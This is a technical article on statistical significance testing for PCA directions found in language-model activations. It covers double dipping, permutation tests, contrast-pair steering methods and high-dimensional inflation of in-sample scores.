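# Testing directions found by PCA in model activations: how much statistical significance survives when the same data are used twice

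## PCA on activations and the problem of using data twice

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises a large table of numbers by a few directions along which its rows differ most. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, apply it to the internal states of language models. To work out what a direction means, they usually ask which prompts lie at its two ends, which neurons contribute to it, or whether it lines up with a concept such as formality or honesty. They often answer with a p-value computed from the same data that produced the direction. That p-value may be valid or worthless, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

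In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the practice of running PCA on activations to Elman, who used it in 1991 to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

### From activations to scores and loadings

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, which every layer revises. An activation is such a list, recorded at a chosen point in the computation. In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, researchers often record the residual stream, which Barez and colleagues describe as a shared channel that each layer reads from and adds its output to. The length of the list, d, is fixed for a given model and is usually in the thousands.

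Suppose a researcher runs n prompts and keeps one activation from each, say at the last token. Stacking them gives the activation matrix X, with n rows (one per input) and d columns (one per coordinate). PCA subtracts each column's mean, then finds the unit vector a along which the rows vary most. This vector maximises a′Sa subject to a′a = 1, where S is the covariance matrix of the coordinates (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). The solution, called the first component, is the eigenvector of S with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue equals the variance along the direction. Each later component solves the same problem among directions perpendicular to all earlier ones.

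An invented example with four prompts and three coordinates is small enough to check by hand. The column means are already zero.

| Prompt | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Score on first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that √2 is irrational | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Convert 40 miles to kilometres | 4 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Suggest a film for tonight | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Write a poem about rain | −6 | −3 | 0 | −6 |
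| *Loading* | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | |

The first component here is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and accounts for 71% of the total variance. A loading is the weight of one coordinate in the direction, so there is one per column. A score is the projection of one input onto the direction, so there is one per row; for the first prompt it is 2 × 2/3 + 5 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 = 6. Multiplying the direction by −1 would give an equally good solution, so the positive sign of the mathematical prompts' scores is arbitrary.

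Papers use the word "loading" in different senses. Jolliffe and Cadima give the standard usage, described above, and *From Directions to Regions* (2026), an interpretability paper, is close to it in calling its direction vectors loadings. But in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) use the loading of a role on a component to mean the role's projection, which is a score. "The loadings are significant" could therefore be a claim about neurons or about prompts, and the two claims need different tests. From here on, a loading always belongs to a coordinate.

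### Naming a direction by its extremes

PCA does not label the directions it finds. To label one, researchers sort the inputs by score and read the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Lu and colleagues did this by hand, while others use a language model. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of Reddit posts, gave a model the 30 highest-scoring and 30 lowest-scoring posts for a component and asked it for the three most plausible interpretations, each with a name of at most five words.

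Readers of the four-prompt table would probably call the direction "mathematics", but "has one right answer" and "not about leisure" fit just as well. Using thousands of inputs reduces this ambiguity less than one might hope. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on BERT, an earlier language model. Annotators looked at the top-scoring sentences for 25 of the model's own coordinates and found a pattern in 80% of the sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, but in only 14% of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. The samples are small and come without confidence intervals, but the gap between 14% and 80% is unlikely to be due to chance, and there is no visible gap between the model's coordinates and random directions. Sentences with nearby activations tend to be similar, so the top-scoring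 sentences for almost any direction will look coherent. A convincing name is therefore very weak evidence that a direction is special.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a broader problem. Several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a similar artefact in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and used the standard analyses of the day to obtain "brain regions" that predicted social emotions.

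### What a p-value promises

Significance tests are meant to check this sort of reading. The analyst starts from a null hypothesis, usually that some association does not exist, and picks a test statistic, such as a correlation or a difference in means. The null distribution describes which values the statistic would take, and how often, if the null hypothesis were true. The p-value is the probability, under that distribution, of a value at least as extreme as the observed one. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, a misreading that Wasserstein and Lazar correct in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, written for the American Statistical Association.

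A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. An analyst who rejects whenever p ≤ 0.05 should make this error in at most 5% of the cases where the null holds. A p-value is valid if the corresponding bound holds at every threshold α, that is, if P(p ≤ α) ≤ α under the null. Analysts can check any testing procedure by running it many times on data with no association and looking at the p-values. If too many fall near zero, the procedure overstates significance. Chung and Storey (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Variables Driving Systematic Variation*, checked their procedure this way, by testing whether the null p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

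A permutation test builds the null distribution from the data, which avoids textbook formulas whose assumptions activations may not satisfy. Suppose that, before running the model, someone had labelled the first two prompts in the table "mathematical" and the other two "not mathematical". Their mean scores are 4.5 and −4.5, a difference of 9. If the labels had nothing to do with the activations, every way of assigning two "mathematical" labels to the four prompts would have been equally likely. There are six ways, and only one gives a difference as large as 9, so the one-sided p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is the smallest possible with four prompts. The test relies on exchangeability, which means that under the null hypothesis, reordering the labels leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

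With more inputs the number of orderings explodes, and analysts draw a random sample of M shuffles. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, give the usual formula:

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose statistic is at least the observed one) / (1 + M)

The added 1 counts the original arrangement. If 4 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the observed value, p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The smallest possible p with 999 shuffles is 0.001.

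### Double dipping

Suppose instead that the analyst came up with the label "mathematical" only after sorting the prompts by score and noticing two mathematical questions at the top. The difference is still 9 and the formula still gives 1/6. But the shuffling test is valid only if the labels were fixed beforehand. Here the analyst would have found some label for whichever two prompts came out on top, so the calculation would always have given its smallest possible value.

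Statisticians use the term "double dipping" for using the same data to choose a question and then to answer it as if it had been fixed in advance. *Inference conditional on selection*, a review by Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), cites Koopmans raising the concern in 1949 and quotes Breiman, who in 1992 called the practice "a quiet scandal". It also quotes Tukey, who thought it an obvious mistake to give up exploring data in order to confirm things. Exploration becomes a problem when its results are given a p-value whose derivation assumes that no exploration took place.

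Researchers can use the same data twice without running a long list of tests. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, describes researchers who record neurons before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then group the neurons by baseline activity and find that the quiet ones became more active. However, some of those neurons were quiet at baseline only by chance and would have measured higher the second time even without the manipulation.

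In their clearest demonstration, Neufeld and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, each with a true value, and measured each one once with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. They selected the candidate with the largest measurement and put the classical 90% confidence interval around it, which is the measurement plus or minus 1.645. For a candidate named in advance, that interval would contain the true value in 90% of repetitions. Candidate 1 had a true value of 0 (no signal), 3.5 (medium) or 7 (strong), and the other 99 had true values of 0. They simulated 2,000 datasets for each setting, then repeated the exercise for two other kinds of selection. In one, an algorithm splits the observations into two regions and the analyst estimates the mean of the higher region. In the other, a clustering algorithm divides the observations into two groups and the analyst estimates how far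 the groups differ on one column of the same data.

| What the analyst selects | Coverage, no signal | Coverage, medium signal | Coverage, strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 100 measurements | 0.85% | 77.9% | 88.8% |
| Higher of two regions | 35.8% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Two clusters | 37.0% | 85.8% | 90.6% |

Simple arithmetic gives a figure close to 0.85%. With no signal, every true value is zero, and the interval contains zero only if the largest of the 100 measurements is below 1.645. Each measurement has a 95% chance of being below 1.645, so the chance that all 100 are is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6%. An analyst testing at the 10% level would therefore declare a non-existent effect in more than 99% of studies. The largest measurement is typically around 2.5, which would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.012 if that candidate had been chosen in advance.

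With a strong signal, the problem almost disappears. Candidate 1 wins almost every time, so the analyst tests the same hypothesis regardless of the noise, and selection does not distort the result. At intermediate signal strengths, the average coverage combines two very different cases. In a further simulation with a true value of 4, the classical interval covered the truth 93.6% of the time when candidate 1 won, but never when a different candidate won. Double dipping does the most harm when the signal is weak, which is also when researchers rely most on a p-value to decide whether there is a signal at all.

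The false positive rate also depends on how severe the selection is. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) works through a milder case, in which the analyst tests only measurements more than one standard deviation from zero. About 32% of pure-noise measurements pass that filter, and 5% of all pure-noise measurements lie beyond the usual cut-off of 1.96. The nominal 5% test therefore wrongly rejects 5 in every 32 true nulls it is applied to, or about 16%, which is too many but far fewer than 99%.

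PCA already involves selection, because the first component is the direction with the largest sample variance among infinitely many, and some of that variance is noise that happens to align with it. Researchers often add a second round of selection. To find a direction that separates two languages, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) keeps the top 150 components and picks the one with the largest Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means in units of standard deviation. This is a reasonable way to find a direction, but an ordinary p-value for the separation would be misleading if it were computed on the same sentences. If the labels were meaningless and the 150 comparisons independent, the best component would reach p ≤ 0.05 more than 99.9% of the time.

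*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that reusing data is not a problem in itself. An analyst may take a hypothesis from one test and try it with another on the same data, provided the second result is independent of the first. This condition is correct and useful, because some analyses of PCA directions meet it. But the paper's general conclusion that double dipping does not inflate Type I error rates goes too far. In the winner example, the same number is used to pick the candidate and to test it, so the test is not independent of the selection.

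When the same activations supply both the direction and the test, how much statistical significance survives depends on what the analyst tests. If the labels were written down beforehand and PCA computed the direction without them, the analyst can test the direction against the labels, and the p-value needs no correction. Testing whether a neuron contributes to a component is different, because the neuron's own activations helped to build the component. Chung and Storey showed, with genes in place of neurons, that conventional tests then overstate significance, and even pure noise can give a result that looks overwhelming. Many published claims fall between these cases, and for some of them the analyst has to hold back part of the data or use a calculation that allows for the selection.

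## Deciding what is being tested, and whether reuse matters for it

A sentence such as "the first component is a formality direction" combines several claims. It may mean that the component is more than noise, or that formal texts lie at one end of it, and evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the other. Before judging a p-value, an analyst or reviewer must identify which claim it applies to.

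### Four claims about a component

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Usual test | Does reuse bias the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component is more than noise | The coordinates vary independently and share no pattern | Compare the variance along the component with that of a typical direction | Yes, unless the null distribution also comes from running PCA |
| A coordinate or derived feature loads on it | The coordinate has no part in the pattern that the others share | Correlate the coordinate with the scores | Yes |
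| A given input scores high on it | The input would not stand out on a direction that it did not help to find | Compare the input's score with the spread of all scores | Yes |
| An outside label goes with the scores | The labels are unrelated to the activations | Correlate the labels with the scores, or compare group means | No, if the direction is label-blind |

Because PCA maximises sample variance, the first component has more sample variance than a typical direction even when the coordinates are all independent. The comparison is fair if the analyst generates noise datasets, runs PCA on each, and compares the first component from the real data with the first components from the noise.

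For loadings, the problem follows from the algebra. The direction a satisfies Sa = ℓa, where ℓ is the sample variance along it, so the sample covariance between coordinate j and the scores is always ℓ times the loading of coordinate j. In the four-prompt table, multiplying the values of coordinate 1 by the scores and adding gives 2 × 6 + 4 × 3 + 0 × (−3) + (−6) × (−6) = 60, which is the sum of the squared scores, 90, times the loading, 2/3. The same equality would hold for four rows of random numbers. The correlation is the loading rescaled, so it can't serve as independent evidence for the loading.

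Inputs have a similar effect. Each row pulls the direction towards itself, so an input can top the ranking simply because PCA fitted the direction to it. If all the rows were perpendicular to one another and the column means were not subtracted, the first component would point along the longest row, which would get a high score while every other row got zero. Rows of independent noise in thousands of dimensions come close to this case because they are nearly perpendicular.

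An outside label played no part in the calculation that produced the scores. That turns out to be enough for an exact test.

### Why a label-blind direction needs no correction

Write y for the list of n labels, a for the direction, and s = Xa for the scores, with X already centred. The test statistic T(s, y) can be a correlation, a difference in means or anything else that the analyst fixed beforehand. The argument makes two assumptions:

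- The direction is a function of the activations alone, a = f(X).
- Under the null hypothesis, the labels are exchangeable given X, that is, even once the activations are known.

The proof then takes four steps.

1. Hold X fixed. This also fixes the direction and the scores, so the order of the labels is the only random thing left in T(s, y).
2. Every ordering is equally likely under the null. The observed value is therefore a random draw from the list of n! values that T takes over all orderings.
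3. The p-value is the share of that list at least as large as the observed value. Let t be the smallest value in the list whose p-value is at most α. Every ordering with p ≤ α has a statistic of at least t, and by the choice of t such orderings make up at most a fraction α of the list. So P(p ≤ α | X) ≤ α. (If no value qualifies, the probability is zero.)
4. The bound holds for every X, so it also holds on average over X: P(p ≤ α) ≤ α.

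*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) states the general theorem, which covers any statistic. Ramdas and colleagues link it to associations. If the (activation, label) pairs are independent draws and activations are unrelated to labels, one is exchangeable given the other.

The six ways of labelling two of the four prompts "mathematical" show the bound at work.

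| Scores of the two "mathematical" prompts | Difference in mean score | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 9 | 1/6 |
| 6 and −3 | 3 | 2/6 |
| 6 and −6 | 0 | 4/6 |
| 3 and −3 | 0 | 4/6 |
| 3 and −6 | −3 | 5/6 |
| −3 and −6 | −9 | 6/6 |

If all six rows are equally likely, p ≤ 1/6 happens one time in six and p ≤ 2/6 two times in six, as they should. The table is the same wherever the scores came from, so the p-values would be right even if PCA had fitted only noise.

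A permutation test does not need to rerun PCA after every shuffle, because PCA would return the same direction each time. Shuffling the labels leaves X unchanged. Shuffling the rows of X reorders the scores in the same way but does not change the direction, since the covariance matrix does not depend on row order. *DOMIC* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in how variables depend on each other, gives the general condition under which analysts may compute features once and permute them. Computing features from the permuted data must give the same features in the permuted order.

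So testing this claim doesn't require splitting the data. Setting aside half the inputs would reduce statistical power without making the test more valid. The analyst can also make any other decision that doesn't use the labels, such as dropping outliers, rescaling coordinates or picking the layer where the first component explains the most variance. If the labels are independent and normally distributed given the activations, the usual t-test for a correlation is exact for any fixed set of scores, including scores from PCA.

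Rejecting the null hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the activations does not show that the labels are related to the component PCA would find with unlimited inputs. The labels may be related to the activations only along other directions. The component found in a finite sample always tilts away from the one PCA would find with unlimited inputs, and it may tilt towards the label. The test can then correctly reject the null, but the association belongs to the direction PCA found in this sample.

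Assuming that the labels are exchangeable has to be justified by knowledge of how they arose. *DOMIC* shows that a test can refute exchangeability but no procedure can certify it from a single dataset. For example, if a hundred prompts come from five templates and every prompt from a template has the same label, the labels aren't exchangeable across the hundred prompts.

### What breaks the argument

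If the component is chosen by its correlation with the label, the direction depends on y and the first assumption fails. Because the theorem allows any statistic, we can fix this by using the largest absolute correlation over all the candidate components and recomputing that maximum in every shuffle.

Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, scored 636 short sentences from −5 to 5 on a scale running from despair to serenity, and fitted regressions to predict the scores from a model's representations. Zhao then shuffled the scores 200 times, keeping the representations fixed, and repeated the whole protocol for each shuffle, including the fitting and the 20 train–test splits. For all five representations, the regressions predicted the real scores better than any of the shuffled ones, which gives the smallest p-value possible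 with 200 shuffles, 1/201 or 0.00498. The test is valid even though the regression direction comes from the labels, because the direction was refitted after every shuffle.

The proof does not cover one of the five p-values. For the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Zhao chose layer 24 based on a preliminary sweep that used the annotations, and the shuffles did not repeat that sweep. This probably matters little here, because the regression explained 78% of the variance in held-out scores while the shuffles stayed near chance. Picking the best layer could hardly close a gap that large, though it could close the smaller gap left by a weak association. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing the layer on a validation portion of the training data, fitting principal components on training rows only, and scoring the test set once.

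**If the analyst names the concept after reading the top inputs**, the label is a function of the scores, and exchangeability fails. Testing on new inputs helps, but having other people rate the same inputs without seeing the scores does not, because the analyst chose the concept for its fit to those inputs.

Interpreting the components is harmless in itself. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) lists the vocabulary tokens that each of ten components promotes most. The positive ends promote analytical words such as "reasoning" and "rationale". The negative ends promote a mix of words of agreement and code fragments that have no clear connection to sycophancy, as the paper acknowledges. It is reasonable to hypothesise from these tokens that the components contrast analytical with agreeable language, but this hypothesis has not yet been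 tested.

**Testing features computed from the same activations.** These features include a single neuron, the length of the activation vector, membership of a cluster, and the output of a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses each activation as a small number of active features). Fixing X also fixes the feature's values, so only one ordering of them is possible. Shuffling them breaks a link that exists by construction, which makes the link look like a discovery. The opposite error is also possible. Scores on two different components are always exactly uncorrelated in the sample, so a test of one against the other will never find anything.

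**Building the direction from the labels.** The simplest direction built from the labels is the difference between the mean activations of two groups. With 50 inputs per group and activations that are independent noise in 4,096 coordinates, the groups are about 13 standard deviations apart along this direction. Random directions are a poor baseline for this separation because they aren't fitted to the labels.

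Refitting the direction to shuffled labels is a better control than using random directions, because the refitted direction can fit noise just as the original can. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses both controls. It examines why a small language model does worse than chance at a name-completion task during part of its training. One possible cause is a direction that encodes whether a name has appeared before. This direction was "fitted in distribution rather than held out", on the same 300 prompts used for the evaluation. If the direction were the cause, removing it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290, and to 0.230 when the researchers removed four times as much. Neither the five random directions nor the decoder refitted to shuffled labels produced the same steady decline.

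### PCA on contrast pairs

Researchers often look for a concept with contrast pairs. Each pair contains two versions of a prompt, a positive one that expresses the concept and a negative one that doesn't. Whether PCA on these pairs uses the positive and negative labels depends on a detail of the preprocessing.

EasySteer is a software framework for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) describe two variants of PCA in the framework. Given K pairs, let Dₖ be the activation of the positive member of pair k minus that of the negative member.

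The variant called Center PCA subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members. This leaves Dₖ/2 and −Dₖ/2, so the rows come in mirror images and their mean is zero. PCA then works on the matrix

(1/4K) Σ DₖDₖ′

Swapping the labels of a pair turns Dₖ into −Dₖ. Since (−Dₖ)(−Dₖ)′ = DₖDₖ′, this changes neither the matrix nor the direction.

Diff PCA applies PCA to the differences Dₖ themselves. Without centring, its matrix is four times the one above and the direction is identical. PCA normally subtracts the column means first, however, and the formula that Xu and colleagues give for Diff PCA leaves open whether it does so here. With centring the matrix becomes

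(1/K) Σ DₖDₖ′ − D̄D̄′

where D̄ is the mean difference. Swapping a pair's labels changes D̄, so the labels now help to determine the direction.

An invented example with four pairs and two coordinates shows how much this can matter. In every pair, the concept adds 2 to coordinate 1, while coordinate 2 goes up or down by 1 for unrelated reasons.

| Pairs with swapped labels | Differences | Mean difference | Direction without centring | Direction with centring |
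|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1), (2, −1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Pair 1 | (−2, −1), (2, −1), (2, 1), (2, −1) | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.98, 0.21) |
| Pairs 1 and 2 | (−2, −1), (−2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Without centring, PCA finds the concept whatever the labels are. With centring, it finds the concept when the labels are scrambled but misses it completely when they are correct, because centring removes the shift that all four pairs share.

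The developer bamdad reports this failure in repeng, another steering library, in *Two bugs in repeng*. The positive prompt was always the same, so centring left only the variation among the negative prompts. At every layer, the direction matched the first principal component of the negative prompts alone, with an absolute cosine similarity of 1.000. The bug report covers only this design, and the problem will usually be smaller when both prompts in a pair vary.

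*Representation Engineering* (2023), which did much to popularise PCA on contrast pairs, flips the sign of every other difference before running PCA to find functions such as honesty. With an even number of pairs, the shared shift then cancels out of the mean, so centring can't remove it. The paper calls its use of PCA unsupervised, which is nearly right for this step. But the mean of the flipped differences is rarely exactly zero, so subtracting it can still let in a little label information. Leaving out the centring, or including both Dₖ and −Dₖ for every pair, prevents this.

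**The choice of sign.** Since the sign of a component is arbitrary, EasySteer compares the average projections of the positive and negative members and reverses the direction if the positive average is lower. Without centring, this is the only step that uses the labels. It guarantees that the positive group has the higher average, so a one-sided test would give half the correct p-value. A two-sided test corrects for this exactly.

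In the example, the differences along (1, 0) are 2, 2, 2 and 2, with a sum of 8. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to swap labels within pairs. One gives a sum of 8 and another gives −8, so the two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. Choosing the sign from the data and then counting only the sum of 8 would give 1/16, or 0.0625.

The shuffles have to stay within pairs, because reassigning labels freely across all the prompts could give both members of a pair the same label and leave their difference undefined. Analysts should also draw from every possible pattern of swaps, not only the "balanced" patterns that swap exactly half the pairs, even though those look the most thoroughly scrambled. Ramdas and colleagues discuss the equivalent shortcut for randomised experiments, which can make p-values substantially too small. The standard formula works if combining any two permitted shuffles always gives another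 permitted one. The full set of within-pair swaps meets this condition, unlike the balanced set. In a four-observation example from Ramdas and colleagues with a badly chosen set of shuffles, p = 1/3 occurs half the time under the null, when a valid test would give a p-value that low at most a third of the time.

An exact test can still test an uninteresting hypothesis. If every positive prompt contains the word "honest" and every negative one "dishonest", the activations will almost certainly differ in a consistent way. A tiny p-value then only confirms what everyone already expected, that the activations depend on the wording.

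**Difference-in-means directions.** Averaging the differences instead of running PCA gives D̄, a direction that depends on the labels throughout. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that the mean of differences is the optimal vector for steering negative examples towards positive ones, under its formal definition of the task, and finds that it beats PCA on most of the tasks tested. Results in EasySteer are more mixed. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, steering with the mean difference raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 50.6% to 56.8%, while PCA raised it to 62.7%. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the mean difference was ahead by less than a point.

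To test significance, the analyst has to recompute D̄ after every set of swaps or evaluate it on new pairs. In the four-pair example, D̄ has length 2. Only two of the 16 swap patterns reach that length, so p is again 0.125.

Sometimes the choice between testing the first principal component and testing the mean difference hardly matters. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) reports that the first component captures most of the mean difference between activations on reasoning questions and on memory questions. When the gap between two groups is the largest source of variance in the pooled data, PCA finds it without using the labels, so the analyst can test the component instead of the mean difference without a correction.

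PCA software can add randomness. According to bamdad, repeng used a randomised algorithm without a fixed seed, and for weak concepts the cosine similarity between directions from different runs on identical data fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. This randomness does not affect the validity of the p-value if it is independent of the labels. But an analyst who reruns the extraction until the groups separate well has used the labels to select the direction, which reintroduces the selection problem.

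### Which population the p-value refers to

In most sciences a p-value allows for noise in the measurements, such as the variation in a neuron's response each time the same picture appears. But a language model that reads the same input twice produces the same activation, apart from rounding. *World Properties without World Models* checked this on 60 random names per model and dataset by comparing activations stored at 16-bit precision with activations recomputed on a different processor. The cosine similarity between them was above 0.999.

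The randomness therefore usually has to come from the choice of inputs. For example, when the text itself determines the label, such as whether a prompt is a mathematical question, neither the label nor the activation can vary once the prompt is chosen. The labels are exchangeable only if the researcher drew the prompts at random from a population in which labels and activations are unrelated. If the inputs are a complete list, such as the fifty US states, there is no wider population to generalise to. A correlation between score and latitude is then a fact about fifty activations, and a permutation p-value measures how rarely a random reassignment of latitudes would produce a correlation at least as strong.

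The same point changes the meaning of a claim about a single input. The input's score on a given direction is known exactly, but the direction itself is uncertain because a different sample of inputs would have produced a different one. *Representation Engineering* typically derives its directions from 5 to 128 stimuli. Across 15 random draws of the stimuli, a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a truthfulness benchmark averaged 49.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The paper attributes occasional bad runs on other benchmarks to small samples that happen to share some superficial feature, which the first component then captures.

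Often the data are not a random sample. The 636 sentences in Zhao's study were written for it, mostly in the first person, to fit seven tiers from "Collapse" to "Unity". The p-value of 0.005 therefore supports a claim only about other sentences written in the same way to fit the same scheme. Zhao accepts this limit and makes no general claim about how people express their states of mind. Counts of words and word pairs, without a language model, explained 44% of the variance in the scores, so part of the association comes from vocabulary.

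A study that runs one model on 20,000 tokens has a large sample of inputs but only one model, so adding more tokens can't support a claim about other models. *Structural Inference* (2025) tests variation across inputs and across models separately. It applies PCA to susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a small language model respond to changes in the data. It repeats the measurement on ten independent draws of 20,000 tokens from each dataset to show how much the components depend on the inputs. It also trains three more models from different random seeds to see whether the findings depend on the training run.

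## How large the inflation is

How badly double dipping distorts a test on a PCA direction depends mainly on the aspect ratio γ and the population eigenvalue λ. The aspect ratio γ = d/n is the number of coordinates divided by the number of inputs. The eigenvalue λ is the true variance along a component, in units of the background noise variance. It includes the noise, so λ = 1 means there is no signal, and λ − 1 measures the signal.

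### Formulas for a component in noise

*Convergence and Prediction of Principal Component Scores in High-Dimensional Settings* (Lee, Zou and Wright, 2010) combines earlier results on PCA in noisy data and adds formulas for scores. It assumes a few components with λ above 1 and noise of variance 1 in every other direction. The formulas are limits as n and d grow in a fixed ratio, and they don't require normally distributed data. The last two columns apply them to a component with λ = 11 in a model with 4,096 coordinates.

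| Quantity | Formula | n = 200 (γ = 20.48) | n = 2,000 (γ = 2.048) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sample eigenvalue in pure noise | (1 + √γ)² | 30.5 | 5.9 |
| Detection threshold for λ | 1 + √γ | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Sample eigenvalue of the component | λ(1 + γ/(λ − 1)) | 33.5 | 13.3 |
| Squared cosine between estimated and true direction | (1 − γ/(λ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(λ − 1)) | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Correlation between estimated and true scores | √(1 − γ/(λ − 1)²) | 0.89 | 0.99 |
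| Spread of held-out scores divided by spread of in-sample scores | (λ − 1)/(λ + γ − 1) | 0.33 | 0.83 |

An input's score is its projection onto the direction that PCA found. Scores are in-sample for inputs that PCA used and held-out for new inputs. True scores instead use the direction that PCA would find with unlimited inputs. "Spread" means standard deviation.

In pure noise, the true variance is 1 in every direction, but with 200 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, PCA finds a direction along which the sample variance is about 30.5, because there are so many directions to choose from. A real component with a true variance of λ = 11 raises that figure only to 33.5.

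The last four rows apply only when λ is above the detection threshold. Below it, the sample eigenvalue is the same as in pure noise, and both the cosine and the score correlation tend to zero. PCA still returns a first component, but its direction is unrelated to the real one. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls this abrupt change the BBP phase transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. It gives two simulated examples with 500 coordinates and 1,000 observations, for which the threshold is λ = 1.71. In the first, λ is 2.5 and the formula predicts a top eigenvalue of 3.33, above the noise maximum of 2.91. In the second, λ is 1.5, which is too weak to produce a separate eigenvalue.

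Solving the threshold for n gives the smallest sample in which PCA can detect a component at all:

n > d/(λ − 1)²

With 4,096 coordinates, a component with λ = 11 needs at least 41 inputs, one with λ = 5 needs 256, and one with λ = 2 needs 4,096. The squared score correlation is 1 − (minimum inputs)/n. For λ = 11 and 200 inputs, it is 1 − 41/200, or about 0.80. Splitting the data in half therefore reduces accuracy as well as the number of test inputs.

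### Why in-sample scores are too large

Lee and colleagues demonstrated the shrinkage with 100 simulated samples, each with 5,000 variables, drawn from three groups of 50, 30 and 20 with different means. They ran PCA on these samples and then projected 100 new samples from the same groups onto the first two components. The new scores were much closer to zero than the original ones. The estimated shrinkage factors were 0.465 for the first component and 0.329 for the second, and dividing the new scores by these factors made them similar to the original scores.

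They also compared the formulas with simulations for values of γ from 1 to 500, using 1,000 datasets for each setting. The predicted cosines and shrinkage factors were within about 0.02 of the simulated averages, even with only 100 samples. The formula for the score correlation was slightly less accurate. In the worst case, it gave 0.87, while the simulations averaged 0.83.

The equation Sa = ℓa also shows how strongly each input pulls the direction towards itself. Rearranged, it makes the direction a weighted sum of the inputs' activations:

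a = (s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ)/(nℓ)

A principal direction is a weighted sum of the inputs used to find it, v = Σ sᵢxᵢ/(nℓ), where xᵢ is the centred activation of input i, sᵢ is its score, and ℓ is the sample eigenvalue. Input i therefore contributes sᵢ|xᵢ|²/(nℓ) to its own score, while the score of a new input contains no such term. In pure noise |xᵢ|² is close to the number of coordinates d, so this contribution is a fraction γ/ℓ of the score, where γ = d/n. With 200 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, the fraction is 20.48/30.5, or about two thirds.

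The same distortion appears when the sample is small and fixed while the number of variables grows. *Adjusting systematic bias in high dimensional principal component scores* (Jung, 2017) simulates 50 observations of 10,000 variables with two real components. PCA stretches the in-sample scores on both components and shrinks the scores of 20 new observations. On the third component, which is noise, the in-sample scores are grossly inflated and the new observations' scores are much smaller. Jung proves that in-sample scores on noise components grow in proportion to the square root of the number of variables, while held-out scores stay bounded.

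The inflation also affects uses other than hypothesis testing, such as setting alarm thresholds. Suppose an analyst finds the λ = 11 component with 200 inputs and sets an alarm to go off when a score exceeds two in-sample standard deviations. The in-sample standard deviation is √33.5, or 5.8, so the threshold is 11.6. Scores on new inputs have a standard deviation of only 1.9, so a new input would trigger the alarm only if its score were about six standard deviations out.

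### False positives for inputs and coordinates

Pure noise gives the clearest measure of the inflation, because every rejection is a false positive. With n = 200 and d = 4,096 again, in-sample scores on the first component have a spread of 1 + √γ, or 5.5 noise units. Held-out scores have a spread of 1, because the new inputs are independent of the direction and the noise has variance 1 in every direction.

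A two-sided 5% test that uses the true noise level flags any input with a score beyond ±1.96. In pure noise, in-sample scores are close to normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5.5, so the share flagged is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.96/5.5, or 0.35, in absolute value, which is about 72%, or 145 of the 200 inputs. The most extreme input would typically lie about 16 noise units from zero and have an extremely small p-value.

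The result depends on how the analyst estimates the noise level. Dividing by the spread of the in-sample scores would flag only about 5% of inputs, because all the scores are stretched by the same factor, which cancels. This works only because the noise vectors here have nearly the same length. An unusually long activation pulls the direction further towards itself and still stands out.

Coordinates are much less affected at this sample size. The loadings of a noise component behave like the entries of a random unit vector, with a spread of 1/√d. The correlation between a coordinate and the scores is approximately its loading times √ℓ, so these correlations have a spread of 5.5/64, or 0.086. A standard correlation test is based on a spread of 1/√n, or 0.071. The ratio of the two spreads is 1 + 1/√γ, or 1.22 here, so the test flags about 11% of coordinates instead of the intended 5%.

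| Inputs | γ | Inflation for inputs, 1 + √γ | Inputs flagged at 5% | Inflation for coordinates, 1 + 1/√γ | Coordinates flagged at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20.48 | 5.5 | 72% | 1.2 | 11% |
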